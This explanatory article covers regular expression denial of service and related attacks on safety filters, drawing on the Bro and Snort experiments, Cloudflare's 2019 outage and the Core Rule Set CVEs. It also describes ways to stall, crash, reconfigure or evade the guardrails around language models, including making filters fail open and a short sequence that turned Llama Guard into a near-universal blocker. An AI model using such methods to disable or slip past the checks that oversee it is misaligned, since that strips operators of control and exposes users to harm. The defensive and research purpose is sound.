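# Regular expression denial of service and other attacks on safety filters

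## What is a guardrail, and how can it be attacked?

A guardrail, or safety filter, is a component that inspects a computer system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and allows, blocks or alters them. Email providers use such filters against spam, companies run them in front of their websites, and chatbot firms put them around the large language model (LLM) that writes the replies. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. It describes these guardrails as external defences that monitor and control what enters and leaves the model without changing the model.

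A guardrail is also a program that processes text from strangers, so attackers can target it. In a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS), an attacker sends text that takes the filter seconds, minutes or far longer to check, and the service behind the filter stops responding. Other attacks use up the filter's memory, crash it while it loads its rules, or change the rules.

### The main kinds

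The simplest guardrail is a list of patterns, like the one a web forum uses to mask swear words. Developers usually write the patterns as regular expressions (regexes), which are short formal descriptions of sets of strings. Red Hat's tutorial *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) starts with a guardrail that checks the user's prompt against a single regex. NVIDIA, which develops the open-source NeMo Guardrails toolkit, suggests using the toolkit's regex filter to block keywords, catch credit card and social security numbers, and do basic screening for profanity.

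A web application firewall (WAF) stands in front of a website and inspects each request before the site's code handles it. Suppose someone types part of a database command into an online shop's search box, hoping the shop's database will run it. The firewall has a rule for such fragments and refuses the request. Many WAF rules are regexes too. But before a WAF can apply its rules, it must split the request into its address, headers, form fields and uploaded files, and the code that does this can also fail.

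A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples rather than relying on a written list. It returns a label or a score, as a spam filter does when it moves a message to the junk folder. For chatbots, *OneShield* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Moderation API, which uses classification to flag or block hate speech, harassment and other breaches of policy.

In an LLM-based guardrail, a large language model reads the content and writes a verdict. A homework helper for children might pass every question to a second model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several models made for this work. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 from its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, WildGuard builds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the ShieldGemma family ranges from 2 to 27 billion parameters. An operator can also prompt an LLM without special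 training to decide whether the user's input may go further, using a check included in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library*. Such a guardrail can be as big as the model it protects, and as expensive to run.

Sources classify guardrails differently. Wang and colleagues sort them by technique into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, sorts them into safeguard LLMs, programmable guardrails and machine-learning guardrails that are not LLMs. A guardrail's category matters less to its security than which programs process the text, because a classifier with a regex step in front of it has all the weaknesses of that step.

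### How to read a pattern

Most characters in a regex match themselves. In `gr(a|e)y`, the letters g, r and y are literal, the vertical bar separates alternatives, and the parentheses mark where the alternatives begin and end, so the pattern matches only "gray" and "grey". A plus means one or more of the character before it, so `go+al` matches "goal", "gooal" and "goooooal", but not "gal". An asterisk means zero or more, so `go*al` matches "gal" too.

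A filter for US social security numbers looks for three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits.

A regex engine is the software that searches text for a pattern. It first compiles the pattern, turning it into an internal program, and then runs that program on the text. Many engines match by backtracking, which means they try one path through the pattern and return to try others when it fails. With some patterns, the number of paths becomes enormous.

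### One chat request, three programs

A customer asks a bank's chat assistant why the bank charged her twice in March. A pattern filter first compares her message with every regex on its list, such as those for card numbers and phrases common in jailbreaks. Nothing matches, so the message goes to the language model, which drafts a reply. An output filter then checks the draft, perhaps for another customer's account number, before she sees anything. If either filter had flagged the text, she would have received a stock refusal.

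NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes the same order, with input checks before the call to the LLM and output checks before the reply reaches the user. It adds checks on retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, and the model's calls to outside tools.

The three programs in the bank's assistant stand in series, and the customer gets her answer only if all of them work. If they break down independently of one another, the share of time for which the service is up is the product of their separate shares:

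A = A(input filter) × A(model) × A(output filter)

If a system needs three components to work, including the model, and each is available 99.9% of the time, the whole system is available about 99.7% of the time. That means about 26 hours of outage a year, compared with about 9 for the model alone. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a personal blog post, makes the same point about guardrails that refuse everything when they break. It also criticizes operators for not planning capacity for the guardrail or monitoring it as they do the main product.

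The multiplication overestimates reliability, though, because it treats breakdowns as accidents. An attacker who can stall the input filter at will can set the first factor to zero, which stops the system however reliable the model is. The attacker may not need to send much. If the filter checks messages one at a time and one message occupies it for a minute, everybody in the queue waits a minute. Engineers call such a filter a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure alone stops the whole system.

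This is a denial of service (DoS), an attack that makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. The glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* from the US standards institute NIST covers both preventing authorised access and delaying time-critical operations, where "time-critical" may mean milliseconds or hours depending on the service. So an attack that slows a filter without crashing it can still count as a DoS. For a chat assistant, a one-minute delay is probably as bad as an outage.

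When a filter gives no verdict, it can either refuse the request, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. Failing closed cuts the bank's customers off from the assistant, while failing open keeps the assistant available without the filter's protection. Choosing between them is a policy decision that depends on what the filter guards. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains a public list of software weaknesses, defines failing open more broadly in *CWE-636*, as a design in which an error makes a product fall back to a less secure state than other states available to it. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. If an attacker overflows the switch's address table with forged traffic, the switch may start broadcasting every message to all connected machines, including an eavesdropper's.

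### Evading a filter and attacking it

Research on guardrails for language models deals mostly with evasion, in which the filter runs as it should and gives the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues put this formally. They write the guardrail as a function, Assess, that returns either "allow" or "block" for a text. For a guardrail that inspects the prompt P, a jailbreak succeeds when

Assess(guardrail, P) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True

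where R is the model's response, G is the harmful goal, and JUDGE is a classifier that decides whether the response meets the goal. The attacker has to get past the guardrail and also past the model's own safety training.

In this definition, Assess always returns an answer. A real filter may still be matching when the connection times out, run out of memory, or crash at startup because of one of its rules. It may also return "allow" for everything because someone has rewritten its rules. Attacks that cause these failures target the filter itself, and ReDoS is one of them. They also differ from evasion in what the attacker has to write, because a text that stalls a filter need not contain anything a human moderator would object to.

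Tests designed to measure evasion can easily miss all this. Wang and colleagues do more than most. Besides accuracy, they measure the extra delay the guardrail causes, the extra graphics memory it uses and the share of harmless queries it wrongly blocks. But they calculate the delay by comparing average response times with and without the guardrail. An operator needs that average to plan for an ordinary day, but it reveals very little about the worst input. A filter could add ten milliseconds on average in tests and ten minutes on a text that nobody tested.

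The distinction is unclear in two cases. In the first, someone crashes a fail-open filter and then sends a harmful request, attacking the filter in order to evade it. In the second, an attacker tricks a filter into blocking everybody. tianpan.co describes research on Llama Guard 3 in which a sequence of roughly 30 characters, once inside a shared prompt template or a client's settings, made the guardrail reject over 97% of the user requests that included it. As in evasion, Llama Guard was running normally but returning wrong verdicts. The attack still belongs with denial of service, because legitimate users lose the service.

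### What the attacker controls

An attacker may control the text the filter inspects, the pattern it applies, or the configuration that determines what it does.

Control of the text is the easiest to get, because anyone who can send a request has it. NVIDIA's regex filter can run on user inputs, on the model's outputs and on passages retrieved from a knowledge base. The author of a retrieved document can therefore supply text to the filter without opening the chat, and a user can also influence the text it checks by steering what the model writes. An attacker who controls only the text depends on an existing weakness, such as a pattern that its author never tested on awkward input.

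The filter operator's developers or security staff normally write the patterns, or a vendor supplies a ready-made set of rules. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* shows the usual arrangement, in which the person who deploys the guardrail writes the regexes into its settings. Some services also let customers or volunteer moderators add patterns, so the author may be a stranger to the operator. An attacker who can write a pattern doesn't have to rely on someone else's mistake, and can also attack the regex engine itself, for instance by triggering a bug in pattern compilation that crashes the filter before it inspects any text.

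Configuration covers more than the patterns. It determines which checks run and on which traffic, where the filter loads its rules from, and what happens when a check fails. Administrators normally control it, but an attacker who gets content into it (configuration injection) can switch a check off or make it block the wrong people, without needing a slow pattern or a crash. The same person can often change both the patterns and the rest of the configuration. In Red Hat's example, the regexes are in the same file as the list of personal data that the guardrail should detect, so anyone who can edit that file can change both. A shared platform, however, may let customers submit rules but not change the settings.

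### How flaws get on the record

Much of what the public knows about attacks on filters comes from security advisories, which use a few labels that are easy to read too much into.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is the public name of one software vulnerability. It consists of "CVE", a year and a sequence number. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the year is when the identifier was assigned or the flaw became public, which can be long after someone introduced or discovered the flaw. The record contains a short description and references, but no estimate of risk. If one party denies that the issue is a vulnerability, the program may mark the record as disputed without taking a side.

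Severity has a separate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and anything from 9.0 up is "critical". NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", so a high score for a bug in a filter is mainly a reason to read the advisory. The scores that NIST's analysts publish in the National Vulnerability Database reflect a flaw's innate characteristics, not whether anyone is exploiting it or how much a given organisation depends on the software. When a vendor withholds the details, the analysts assume the worst, so a flaw with no public details gets a 10.0.

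A missing score is even less informative than it used to be. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse them all. It now postpones those it considers lowest priority, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which provides evidence of real attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw in the wild, and a clear remedy such as an update. A failed attack on a decoy system counts as exploitation, but scanning for the flaw or publishing code that demonstrates it does not. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, four factors determine how quickly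 federal agencies must patch a flaw: whether it is in the KEV catalog, how exposed the system is, how far attackers can automate the exploit, and what damage it allows.

A listing is therefore good evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that they haven't. It may be especially weak for denial of service, because a company whose filter stalls for ten minutes may restart it and never find out what caused the stall.

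## Why can a short pattern take so long to match?

A regex engine usually matches a pattern against a text with no noticeable delay. The slow cases come from patterns that can match the same text in many ways, run on an engine that tries those ways one after another. With such a pattern, a text of about fifty letters can take a processor two months to check.

### States and arrows

Regexes began as a notation invented by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, with only sequence, alternatives and repetition. Every pattern in that notation corresponds to a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that are each labeled with a character. To check a text, you begin in the start state and, for each character, follow an arrow with that label. The text matches if you end in an accepting state. The automaton for `gr(a|e)y` has five states in a row, with two arrows from the third to the fourth,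 one for `a` and one for `e`.

In that diagram, the next character always determines which arrow to follow. In a nondeterministic automaton, two arrows with the same letter can leave the same state, so one text can take several paths. The text matches if at least one path ends in an accepting state, but the definition doesn't include a method for finding such a path. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 35 papers on ReDoS and the engines of the major programming languages, trace most engines to one of two methods, one by Ken Thompson and the other by Henry Spencer.

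### Thompson's method: all paths at once

In *Regular Expression Search Algorithm* (1968), Thompson criticized earlier search programs for backtracking whenever a promising path failed, which made them slow and took a lot of storage. His own program reads the text once and keeps a list of every state the automaton could be in at that point. For each new character, it replaces the list with the states that can come next.

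The lists could still grow very large. Thompson's example was the pattern `a*a*a*a*a*a*`, which matches exactly the same texts as `a*` but fills the list with redundant entries after a few a's. He fixed this by checking whether an entry was already in the list before adding it. Skipping duplicates doesn't change the result, because two paths that reach the same state at the same point in the text will continue identically. The list then never has more entries than the compiled pattern has instructions.

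Matching therefore takes time at most proportional to the length of the pattern times the length of the text, written O(|E||w|) in *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Kumabe and Uezato, 2026). For a fixed pattern, a text twice as long takes about twice as long to check. An engine with this guarantee is called a linear-time engine. Kumabe and Uezato also cite a proof that no algorithm can be substantially faster if a widely used conjecture in complexity theory holds.

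Some tools go further and convert the automaton into a deterministic one in advance, with one state for each list that could arise. Each character then takes a single lookup, but the table of states can get very big. Berglund, Drewes and van der Merwe (2014) give most versions of the Unix tools awk and egrep as examples in *Analyzing Catastrophic Backtracking Behavior in Practical Regular Expression Matching*.

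### Spencer's method: one path at a time

Spencer had posted a version of his library, which uses the other method, to Usenet from the University of Toronto by 1986, although researchers usually date the method to a 1994 book chapter that explained his code. His program checks whether the current piece of the pattern fits the next part of the text, then calls itself to check the rest. If the rest doesn't fit, it returns to its last choice and tries the next option. It tries alternatives from left to right and repetitions longest first, as described in the manual, *regexp(3)* (Spencer, 1986). When it reaches `a*`, it takes as many a's as it can, then gives them back one at a time until the rest of the pattern fits.

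Spencer warned in his notes that "if you want blazing speed you're in the wrong place". For patterns that begin with a repetition, his library first looks for a fixed string that any match must contain, so that it can reject many texts without backtracking. Perl's *regcomp.c* (1989) has a note at the top thanking Spencer and explaining that the code derives from his.

### Fifty letters, sixty-five days

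Suppose a filter checks whether a whole text matches the pattern `(aa*)*`. The inner part, `aa*`, matches a group of one or more a's, and the outer star allows any number of groups.

The pattern therefore matches a run of a's of any length, as `a*` would. The inner part is `aa*` rather than `a*` because a starred element that can match the empty string may make a simple engine loop forever, a problem Thompson had already noticed.

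In the text "aaab", the b rules out a match, but a backtracking engine reports failure only after trying all four ways to split the a's into groups. It first takes all three a's as one group, fails at the b and goes back. Then it tries "aa" and "a", then "a" and "aa", and finally three groups of one letter each, failing at the same b each time.

A string of n letters has n − 1 gaps between neighbours, and each gap either separates two groups or doesn't. There are therefore 2^(n−1) ways to split the letters, so each extra `a` doubles the work. The table compares the time this takes with the time for the milder pattern `a*a*`, assuming an engine tries 100 million possibilities a second.

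| Letters a before the b | Splits for `(aa*)*` | Time | Attempts for `a*a*` | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 537 million | 5 seconds | 496 | 5 microseconds |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.5 hours | 861 | 9 microseconds |
| 50 | 563 trillion | 65 days | 1,326 | 13 microseconds |

The assumed speed is probably too high. Berglund and colleagues tested a similar pattern, a repeated choice between two identical letters, in the version of Java current at the time. Matching it against a text of 35 a's and a b took about an hour on a desktop PC. That text has 2^35 paths, or about 34 billion, so Java tried roughly ten million a second.

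The exponential column also counts only the splits that use up every a. An engine tries partial splits too. For example, it may stop after two letters and find that the text hasn't ended. Including partial splits brings the total to 2^n. Bhuiyan and colleagues give the time as 2^|w|, where |w| is the length of the whole text, which is the same rate of growth. Thompson's method reads the same fifty a's and the b in 51 steps.

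### When the work grows with the square

In `a*a*`, the first loop can take any number of the n letters in a text, and the second can take any number of those left over. This gives the engine (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 combinations to try, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. That is harmless for a tweet, but 100,000 letters would take about 50 seconds at 100 million attempts per second.

Quadratic growth has caused outages. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, went down for 34 minutes in 2016 because of a pattern for finding spaces at the beginning or end of a text. According to the site's account, which Kumabe and Uezato quote, the engine checked 20,000 characters, then 19,999, then 19,998 and so on, for a total of about 200 million checks. The engineers said this was "not classic catastrophic backtracking" but "was enough". Many writers use that term only for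 exponential growth, but here it also covers polynomial growth. The pattern behind Cloudflare's 2019 outage was also quadratic, and neither incident involved an attacker.

The part of the Stack Overflow pattern that caused the trouble has only one loop, but matching time grows quadratically because the search acts as a second loop. An engine that looks for a match anywhere in a text has to try every starting position, which *Static Analysis for Regular Expression Exponential Runtime via Substructural Logics (Extended)* (2014) models by adding a match-anything loop at each end of the pattern. Developers can easily miss the search loop because it isn't in the written pattern.

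### Ambiguity decides the growth

Ambiguity separates slow patterns from fast ones. Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, define an automaton's ambiguity on a text as the number of different paths by which it accepts that text. On a run of n a's, `a*` has one such path, `a*a*` has n + 1, and `(aa*)*` has 2^(n−1). All three patterns match exactly the same texts, so the difference in ambiguity comes from how each pattern is written.

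Predicting running time also requires counting the paths that the engine abandons halfway. In *Analyzing Matching Time Behavior of Backtracking Regular Expression Matchers*, Weideman, van der Merwe and colleagues count these paths by adding an accepting state to the automaton. Every other state can reach it, and it accepts whatever text remains, so every abandoned path counts as an accepting one. For patterns in Kleene's notation, backtracking time grows no faster than the number of paths in this modified automaton.

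The number of paths a matcher may have to try grows either polynomially or exponentially with the length of the text. It grows exponentially if some state has two different routes back to itself on the same text. In `(aa*)*`, each new a can either continue the current group or start a new one, so the choices multiply. Growth is polynomial if the overlapping loops come one after another, as in `a*a*`, because a path that has left the first loop can't go back. A third such loop makes the growth cubic. If no loops overlap in either way, matching takes linear time.

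A program can work out which case applies without running the pattern. *On the degree of ambiguity of finite automata* showed that the rate of growth can be computed in polynomial time. Berglund and colleagues applied the idea to Java-style matching. Their analysis determines whether failed matches can take exponential time and, if not, finds the degree of the polynomial.

### Why failure is expensive

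A backtracking engine stops at the first path that works. On a string of fifty a's, the pattern `(aa*)*` matches at the first attempt, with all the letters in one group. With `(aa*)*b`, the same string doesn't match, and the engine must rule out every path before it can report a failure. Developers who test a pattern only on texts it should match may therefore never see the slow case.

This matters for a filter that blocks whatever its patterns match, because the patterns normally fail to match. Nearly every message that passes through the bank's chat assistant fails every pattern on the list, usually within the first few characters. Matching is slow when a text fits an ambiguous part of a pattern for a long stretch and then fails.

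A successful match can also be slow if the engine tries many failing paths before the only one that works. In *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, Cox (2007) timed Perl on patterns with n optional a's followed by n required ones, against a text of exactly n a's. The text matches only if the engine skips every optional a, but the engine tries to include them first. Perl took over sixty seconds on a short text. Slow successful matches are harder to predict than slow failures. Berglund and colleagues' test for failed matches takes polynomial time, but their method for matching in general may take exponential time.

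### Why engines kept backtracking

Thompson's method was eighteen years old when Spencer posted his library, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation for the choice of backtracking. Backtracking appealed at first because it was simple. In a message to comp.compilers, Spencer (1993) wrote that its main advantage, apart from smaller tables, was that it was easy to code. He also warned that exploring all possible matches one at a time could be "spectacularly expensive". Most users didn't run into this problem. In his notes to the version of the library explained in the 1994 book, Spencer (*regexp.old*) reported that many had found the speed perfectly adequate.

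Later, programmers came to rely on features that Kleene's notation doesn't have. A backreference matches a repeat of text the pattern has already captured, which lets an editor find a doubled word such as "the the". Lookaround checks the text before or after a point without including it in the match, so a pattern can find "gray" only where "hound" doesn't follow.

Backreferences and lookaround are both easy to add to a backtracking engine. The engine follows one path at a time, so it can store the text that path has captured and compare it with later text. It can handle lookaround by running a smaller match from the current position and then resuming the main match. Bhuiyan and colleagues write that the maintainers of regex engines accepted poor worst-case performance in exchange for these features.

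Thompson's method has trouble with backreferences because it merges paths that reach the same state. Suppose one such path has captured two a's and another three. Without backreferences, the engine can discard one of them. If a backreference comes next, one path needs two more a's and the other needs three, so the engine has to keep both. The list of paths then has no fixed limit and grows with the text. No finite automaton can match backreferences in general, because the captured text may be of any length and the automaton has a fixed number of states.

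Better algorithms only partly solve the problem. For a pattern with k capturing groups, the best known general method takes time proportional to |w|^(1+2k), where |w| is the length of the input. That is cubic for one group. Kumabe and Uezato found a much faster method for patterns that use a backreference at most once in any match, which takes time proportional to |w| log²|w|. But its running time also grows exponentially with the length of the pattern, and they describe the algorithm as quite complex. They also proved, under a standard conjecture, that some patterns with two groups and two backreferences have no near-linear method.

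Backreferences can also slow a pattern that looks safe by the ambiguity rule. The rule assumes that each step along a path takes a fixed amount of time, but a backreference compares a captured string with the text, which takes longer for longer strings. Liu and colleagues describe a pattern with one loop and one backreference whose ambiguity grows only linearly but whose matching time is quadratic, so detectors that count only paths would not flag it.

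Repairs can go wrong for the same reason. Kumabe and Uezato examined two published vulnerabilities, CVE-2017-16114 and CVE-2019-25103, that came from essentially the same pattern, which contains a backreference and takes cubic time to match. The 2019 patch only reduced the matching time to quadratic. The 2017 patch made linear-time matching possible but changed which texts the pattern accepts, and a change like that could cause a safety filter to miss text it should block.

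Spencer thought that users of backreferences "deserve very slow execution". Perl, Python, Java and PHP all adopted backtracking, which can make matching very slow. Go and Rust chose Thompson's approach for their standard engines and left out backreferences.

### What an attacker needs

A ReDoS attack requires that the filter use a backtracking engine, that at least one of its patterns be ambiguous enough to cause super-linear growth in matching time, and that text the attacker controls reach that pattern. Bhuiyan and colleagues add that the system must also lack a sufficient safeguard, such as a time limit on matching, and many mainstream engines now have defences of some kind.

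A guardrail meets the condition about input almost by definition. Whether it has a suitable pattern is partly luck, but an attacker may be able to check. Liu and colleagues point out that the rules of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, are public, so anyone can analyse them for ambiguity. Anyone can do the same with a guardrail that ships with open-source rules.

Servers also limit the length of the text they accept, and how much this helps depends on how quickly matching time grows with length. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that two common web servers, nginx and Apache Tomcat, limit request headers to 8K. At 100 million attempts a second, `a*a*` would take about a third of a second on 8,000 a's, so an attacker would have to send many such requests. The limit doesn't protect `(aa*)*`, which needs only a few dozen letters to become slow.

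In a variant of the attack, a service accepts rules from its users, and the attacker supplies the pattern as well as the text. The attacker may not have to send any text, because other people's messages will stall the filter if the pattern is ambiguous on ordinary words.

Matching with backreferences is NP-complete when the pattern is part of the input, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A linear-time engine avoids this problem by excluding backreferences, but it guarantees linear time only for a fixed pattern, and its running time still grows with the pattern's length. A 10,000-character pattern and a 10,000-character text could require 100 million steps, about a second of work for each message, so a service that accepts patterns from strangers also has to limit pattern length.

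## How have firewalls and intrusion detectors been slowed or stopped?

An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic entering a network and raises an alarm when part of it looks like an attack. Like a web application firewall, it processes whatever strangers send. By 2003, researchers were deliberately overloading these systems to find out what else could get into a network while its detector was busy.

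### Bro and the overfull bucket

The first target was Bro, an open-source intrusion detector later renamed Zeek. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) slowed it down by attacking its hash tables, without using regexes.

A hash table stores items in numbered buckets, and a formula called the hash function assigns each item to a bucket based on its content. If the items spread evenly, the program can find any of them in about one step. If they all land in one bucket, the program must search that bucket every time it adds an item, so adding n items takes about n²/2 comparisons instead of n. This practically never happens with random input, but an attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all land in the same bucket.

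Crosby and Wallach attacked the part of Bro that detects port scans, in which someone tries many of a machine's network ports to find which are open. Bro recorded each source address and port in a table, and its hash function was so simple that 65,536 different packets could have the same hash value. They sent such packets from a laptop to a server that had a 450 MHz processor and was running Bro with only the port-scan detector switched on.

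Bro took 52 seconds to read about 65,000 random packets from a file, but 44.5 minutes to read the same number of colliding packets. Its speed fell from the usual 1,200 packets a second to 24. On live traffic, Bro couldn't keep up, and the operating system discarded the packets Bro hadn't read. An attack at 16 kilobits a second, under a third of what a dial-up modem could carry, made Bro lose 31% of its traffic, or 71% when the packets came in a more damaging order. Ten times the bandwidth raised the loss only to 78%.

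Bro was already easy to overload. A plain flood of connection requests at 400 kilobits a second would have swamped the test server, and the collisions cut the bandwidth needed to about 1/25 of that. The attacker also had to forge source addresses, which some internet providers prevent. The method was less effective against the Squid web cache, where it added only 1.7 milliseconds to each request.

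The proposed fix was universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family each time it starts. For any two different inputs, the chance of a collision stays below a small fixed bound. An attacker who has read the source code still doesn't know which function is in use. In a benchmark on data too large for the processor's cache, one such function handled 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for a simple formula like Bro's.

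Crosby and Wallach found a cruder defence already in use in a program that caches internet addresses. The program stopped searching a hash bucket after 100 entries and treated the item as missing. This does little harm in a cache, which only has to look up the address again, but an intrusion detector that stops searching early may miss a scan.

### Snort and the rules that start over

Snort, an intrusion detector with public rules, had a backtracking problem that arose mostly outside its regex engine. A Snort rule is a list of tests that must succeed in order, such as finding one string, then matching a regex somewhere after it, then finding another string. If a later test fails, Snort goes back to an earlier one, looks for the next place where it succeeds, and repeats the tests that follow. Snort backtracks this way even when every test is a plain string search, so a linear-time regex engine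 would not have solved the problem.

*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) shows that if a rule has k tests that can each succeed in many places, checking a packet of n bytes can take time proportional to n^k. Snort made this worse by joining consecutive packets before checking them. In one measurement, joining two packets doubled the length of the text and multiplied the checking time by almost 16, as expected for k = 4.

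About 8% of the roughly 3,800 rules loaded into the intrusion detector Snort were vulnerable to some degree. On a 2 GHz processor, Snort took 20.6 seconds to check a gigabyte of ordinary traffic. Packets aimed at the worst rule, which inspected email traffic, slowed it to a rate of almost a year per gigabyte, or 1.5 million times slower. Ordinary email traffic was already slow to check, and the attack packets were about 233,000 times slower than that.

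Smith and colleagues then tried to get real intrusions past a running copy of Snort. They launched an exploit from Nimda, a 2001 computer worm, once a second for five minutes, amid 10 megabits a second of background traffic. Snort normally recognized this exploit, but at the same time they sent a few packets designed to slow it down.

| Slowing packets sent | Bandwidth (kilobits per second) | Intrusions detected, out of 300 |
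|---|---|---|
| None | – | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 0.4 | about 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 1.6 | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 2.4 | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | 4.0 | 0 |
| Twenty at the start, then none | 0.8 | 0 |

Twenty packets were enough to stop the intrusion detector Snort from detecting attacks for a full five minutes. During that time it issued only an occasional port-scan warning, though the processor was clearly overloaded.

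The repair was memoization, which means storing results to avoid computing them again. Snort recorded each position from which a test had failed and never repeated that test from that position, so no test could run more than n times on a packet. With further optimizations, the attack packets took 4 to 8.5 times as long to process as average traffic, and Snort used less than 0.1% more memory. When the researchers repeated the two most effective attacks, Snort detected all 300 intrusions.

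Others had proposed a watchdog that aborts a slow check or restarts the detector. Smith and colleagues objected that every abort or restart leaves a gap in detection, whereas memoization finds exactly what the original algorithm found. Snort's developers confirmed the attack and adopted memoization.

The flaw became CVE-2006-6931, which the database entry at GCVE (2007) describes as causing "CPU consumption and detection outage" in Snort versions before 2.6.1. The Linux distribution Gentoo knew of no workaround and told users to upgrade to 2.6.1.2 (*Snort*, 2007). The flaw's severity score was only 5.0, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2006-6931* (2007). The score reflects a partial loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality or integrity, so it leaves out any damage from intrusions that Snort failed to detect.

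### Cloudflare's own rule

Bro and Snort monitored traffic from outside its path in these experiments, so when they fell behind, traffic continued uninspected. When a firewall in the path falls behind, it holds up all the traffic. Cloudflare runs such a firewall in front of its customers' websites, and on 2 July 2019 one new rule made those sites unreachable for 27 minutes.

No attacker was involved in Cloudflare's outage of July 2, 2019. Some people suspected an attack at first, as iTnews' *Rogue regex trips Cloudflare worldwide* reported, but Cloudflare's engineers ruled that out within 20 minutes. The company's chief technology officer described the outage in detail in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019).

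Cloudflare's rule was meant to detect cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in other visitors' browsers. Cloudflare deployed it in a trial mode that logs matches without blocking anything. But the firewall still had to run the rule's regular expression on every request, and even ordinary requests made it backtrack heavily.

Cloudflare released most of its software in stages, first to a location that only its employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test locations, and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new vulnerabilities. This particular firewall rule wasn't urgent, but the procedure still allowed a worldwide release. The distribution system delivered 99% of such changes to every machine, in more than 180 cities, within 2.3 seconds.

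A safeguard against excessive processor use might have contained the damage, but engineers had mistakenly removed it some weeks earlier while reworking the firewall to reduce its processor use. The firewall's regex library used backtracking, and nothing else in the firewall could stop a runaway match. The automated tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests and let the others through, but they didn't check processor use. The test run with the new rule took no longer than earlier ones.

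The rule went out at 13:42 UTC, and the first alarm came three minutes later. Soon afterwards a colleague told Graham-Cumming that Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic. By 14:00 the engineers knew that the firewall was responsible, but they took another seven minutes to switch it off, partly because their internal control panel depended on the network that had failed. Traffic was back to normal at 14:09. The firewall stayed off until 14:52, so Cloudflare's customers had to rely on its other protections until then.

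Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand. It also planned to measure processor use in its tests, switch to a regex engine with guaranteed running times, and release rules in stages except during active attacks. To improve its response to outages, its repairs also included automatic updates to the public status page and an emergency route to the control panel that avoided Cloudflare's own network.

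Graham-Cumming listed eleven causes of the outage, starting with the regex. A staged release or a working processor limit would probably have kept the incident minor. The case is indirect evidence about ReDoS attacks. It shows that a slow pattern can cause an outage at a very large service, but an outside attacker would have to find such a pattern already in use.

### Five reports against the Core Rule Set

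The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of firewall rules from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Volunteers maintain the rules, and many websites run them on ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine. In 2019 CRS had about 200 rules. Most contained regexes, some of which were very long and 10 or 15 years old.

In April 2019 the security researcher Somdev Sangwan published five CVEs for ReDoS in the ModSecurity Core Rule Set (CRS). He had written a script to flag suspicious patterns and then found inputs that made them slow. In *Regular Expression DoS weaknesses in CRS* (2019), the project admitted that it had known of such weaknesses but given them low priority because ModSecurity provided "a safety belt". This was ModSecurity 2's match limit, a setting that made the regex engine give up after a certain amount of work.

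ModSecurity 3, a complete rewrite, came without that setting because its developers feared that changing the limit for the firewall would also change it for the surrounding web server. A pattern that was harmless on version 2 could therefore be dangerous on version 3.

The project tested the five reports and concluded that attackers could directly exploit only one, CVE-2019-11387. According to *CRS project news May 2019*, exploiting it required ModSecurity 3 and a "paranoia level" of 2 or higher, a setting that turns on stricter rules. The other four patterns were slow on their own, but *Announcement* (Sanders, Hop and Folini, 2019) explained that Sangwan's analysis had left out the engine's protections and the changes it makes to a text before matching. For instance, if a firewall first strips certain characters, a text that depends on them never reaches the pattern intact.

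CVE-2019-11391 was one of the four, and concerned rules against attacks on the programming language PHP. Debian's *CVE-2019-11391* includes the maintainers' objection that nobody can exploit the issue through ModSecurity. The listing *CVE-2019-11391* (2019) gives it a severity score of 5.3. *CVE-2019-11387* (2019), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the exploitable flaw the same score, so the scores do not distinguish the real problem from the disputed one.

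The project had an interest in finding its rules safe, but Debian, a Linux distribution that packages them, also saw little danger. Its entry for *CVE-2019-11388*, another of the four, rates the impact as negligible but adds that ModSecurity 3 is affected in non-standard settings. This is a slightly weaker claim of safety than the project's.

Version 3.1.1 of the rules fixed CVE-2019-11387 on 27 June, two months after the report. Sanders and colleagues attribute the delay to how hard it is to rewrite a pattern so that it runs fast and still detects the same attacks.

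### Whose fault is a slow match?

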